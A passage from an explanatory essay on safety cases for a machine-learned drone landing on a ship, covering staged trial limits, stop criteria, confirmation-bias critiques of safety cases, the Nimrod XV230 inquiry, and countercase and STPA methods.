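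| Stage | Sea and wind | People and alternatives | Needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At anchor, wind up to 10 knots | Deck empty, hangar closed, airfield in range | 200 approaches on at least 10 days |
| 2 | Under way in mild seas, wind up to 10 knots | As in stage 1 | 500 approaches on at least 30 days |
| 3 | Up to the full limits | As in stage 1 | 1,500 approaches on at least 60 days, some close to each limit |
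| 4 | Up to the full limits | No airfield needed, deck crew under cover until the rotors stop | Continued monitoring |

The deck must stay empty in stage 1 because the team does not yet know the common-cause rate. If the true rate were one deck strike in 500 approaches, there would be a 33% chance of at least one strike in the first 200. In stage 3, the team should raise the wind and deck-motion limits separately, so that it can tell which one caused any increase in aborts.

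Some events should stop the trial at once: a deck strike, a dangerous descent that the filter misses, a bad reading that reaches both the policy and the filter, or software that does not match the approved version. A gradual problem needs a numerical limit. If the claimed demand rate is 1 in 500 approaches, the team should expect about three demands in 1,500 approaches. It could pause the trial at the seventh demand, since there would be only about a 3% chance of seven or more if the claimed rate were correct.

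A stop order does not help a drone that is already flying, so before stage 4 the ship needs another way to bring it down, such as a conventional landing mode or a planned ditching area.

Hawkins says that temporary restrictions or a halt to operations may be necessary while a team assesses a new doubt. Gohar and colleagues propose recording each doubt on a card that states who raised it, which part of the system it affects, how the team answered it, what risk remains and what would reopen it. After a stop, the team could use the cards to see which claims the event had weakened. The team would still need to find the cause before restarting, even after another hundred approaches without a problem.

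### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warns in her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people who set out to prove a system safe will concentrate on evidence that it is. She adds that somebody can always construct an argument that a system is safe, and concludes that regulators should not base certification on one. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 message to a system safety mailing list, she writes that reviewers have the same bias, and she prefers detailed rules based on past experience.

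The main example of a failed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, later said in *Piper 25*, a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, that the safety case produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not prompted alarm.

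The Nimrod inquiry's words, as Hawkins quotes them, support a criticism of a bad safety case, not of safety cases in general. Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool", but also found that the aircraft would not have been lost if the case had been prepared with proper care. This still shows that people can mistake a bad safety case for a good one. According to Leveson's slides, the inquiry went further and placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases.

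Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argues against safety cases. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, disputes Leveson's statement that industries using them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, saying that published North Sea data do not support it. But the objection that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias is harder to dismiss, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, accept it as credible.

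Hawkins responds by making the search for faults part of building the safety case. After adding each level of claims, the developers must look for reasons it might be wrong. They can rebut a doubt, change the design or the argument, add supporting evidence, set conditions on how crews use the system, or monitor for the problem in service. Independent reviewers then look for doubts the developers missed. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and suggest building a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false.

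Dearstyne and colleagues replace claims with questions that developers must answer with evidence. This does not remove the bias, as their published example shows. When asked whether the system could detect unfamiliar situations, one developer admitted to having no complete answer, then gave an answer that assumed the drone already had a detector. That response is marked with a tick in the table.

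Leveson is right about the danger, but nobody yet has the experience needed to write detailed rules for learned deck landing. Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), would still be useful for the first branch of the safety case. It looks for ways a system can become dangerous while every component works as designed. These include late or incorrect feedback, which is how the Kanpur filter went wrong. According to the slides, an STPA study of a US missile defence system found so many ways to cause an accidental launch that it delayed deployment and testing by six months.

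A countercase for the invented drone could start from the claim that the drone will strike the ship within its first 1,000 approaches. A separate team would build the countercase, with access to the simulator and flight records and the authority to choose some of the test conditions. If the team found a convincing way the drone could strike the deck, the navy would have to change the drone or tighten its limits before the next stage.
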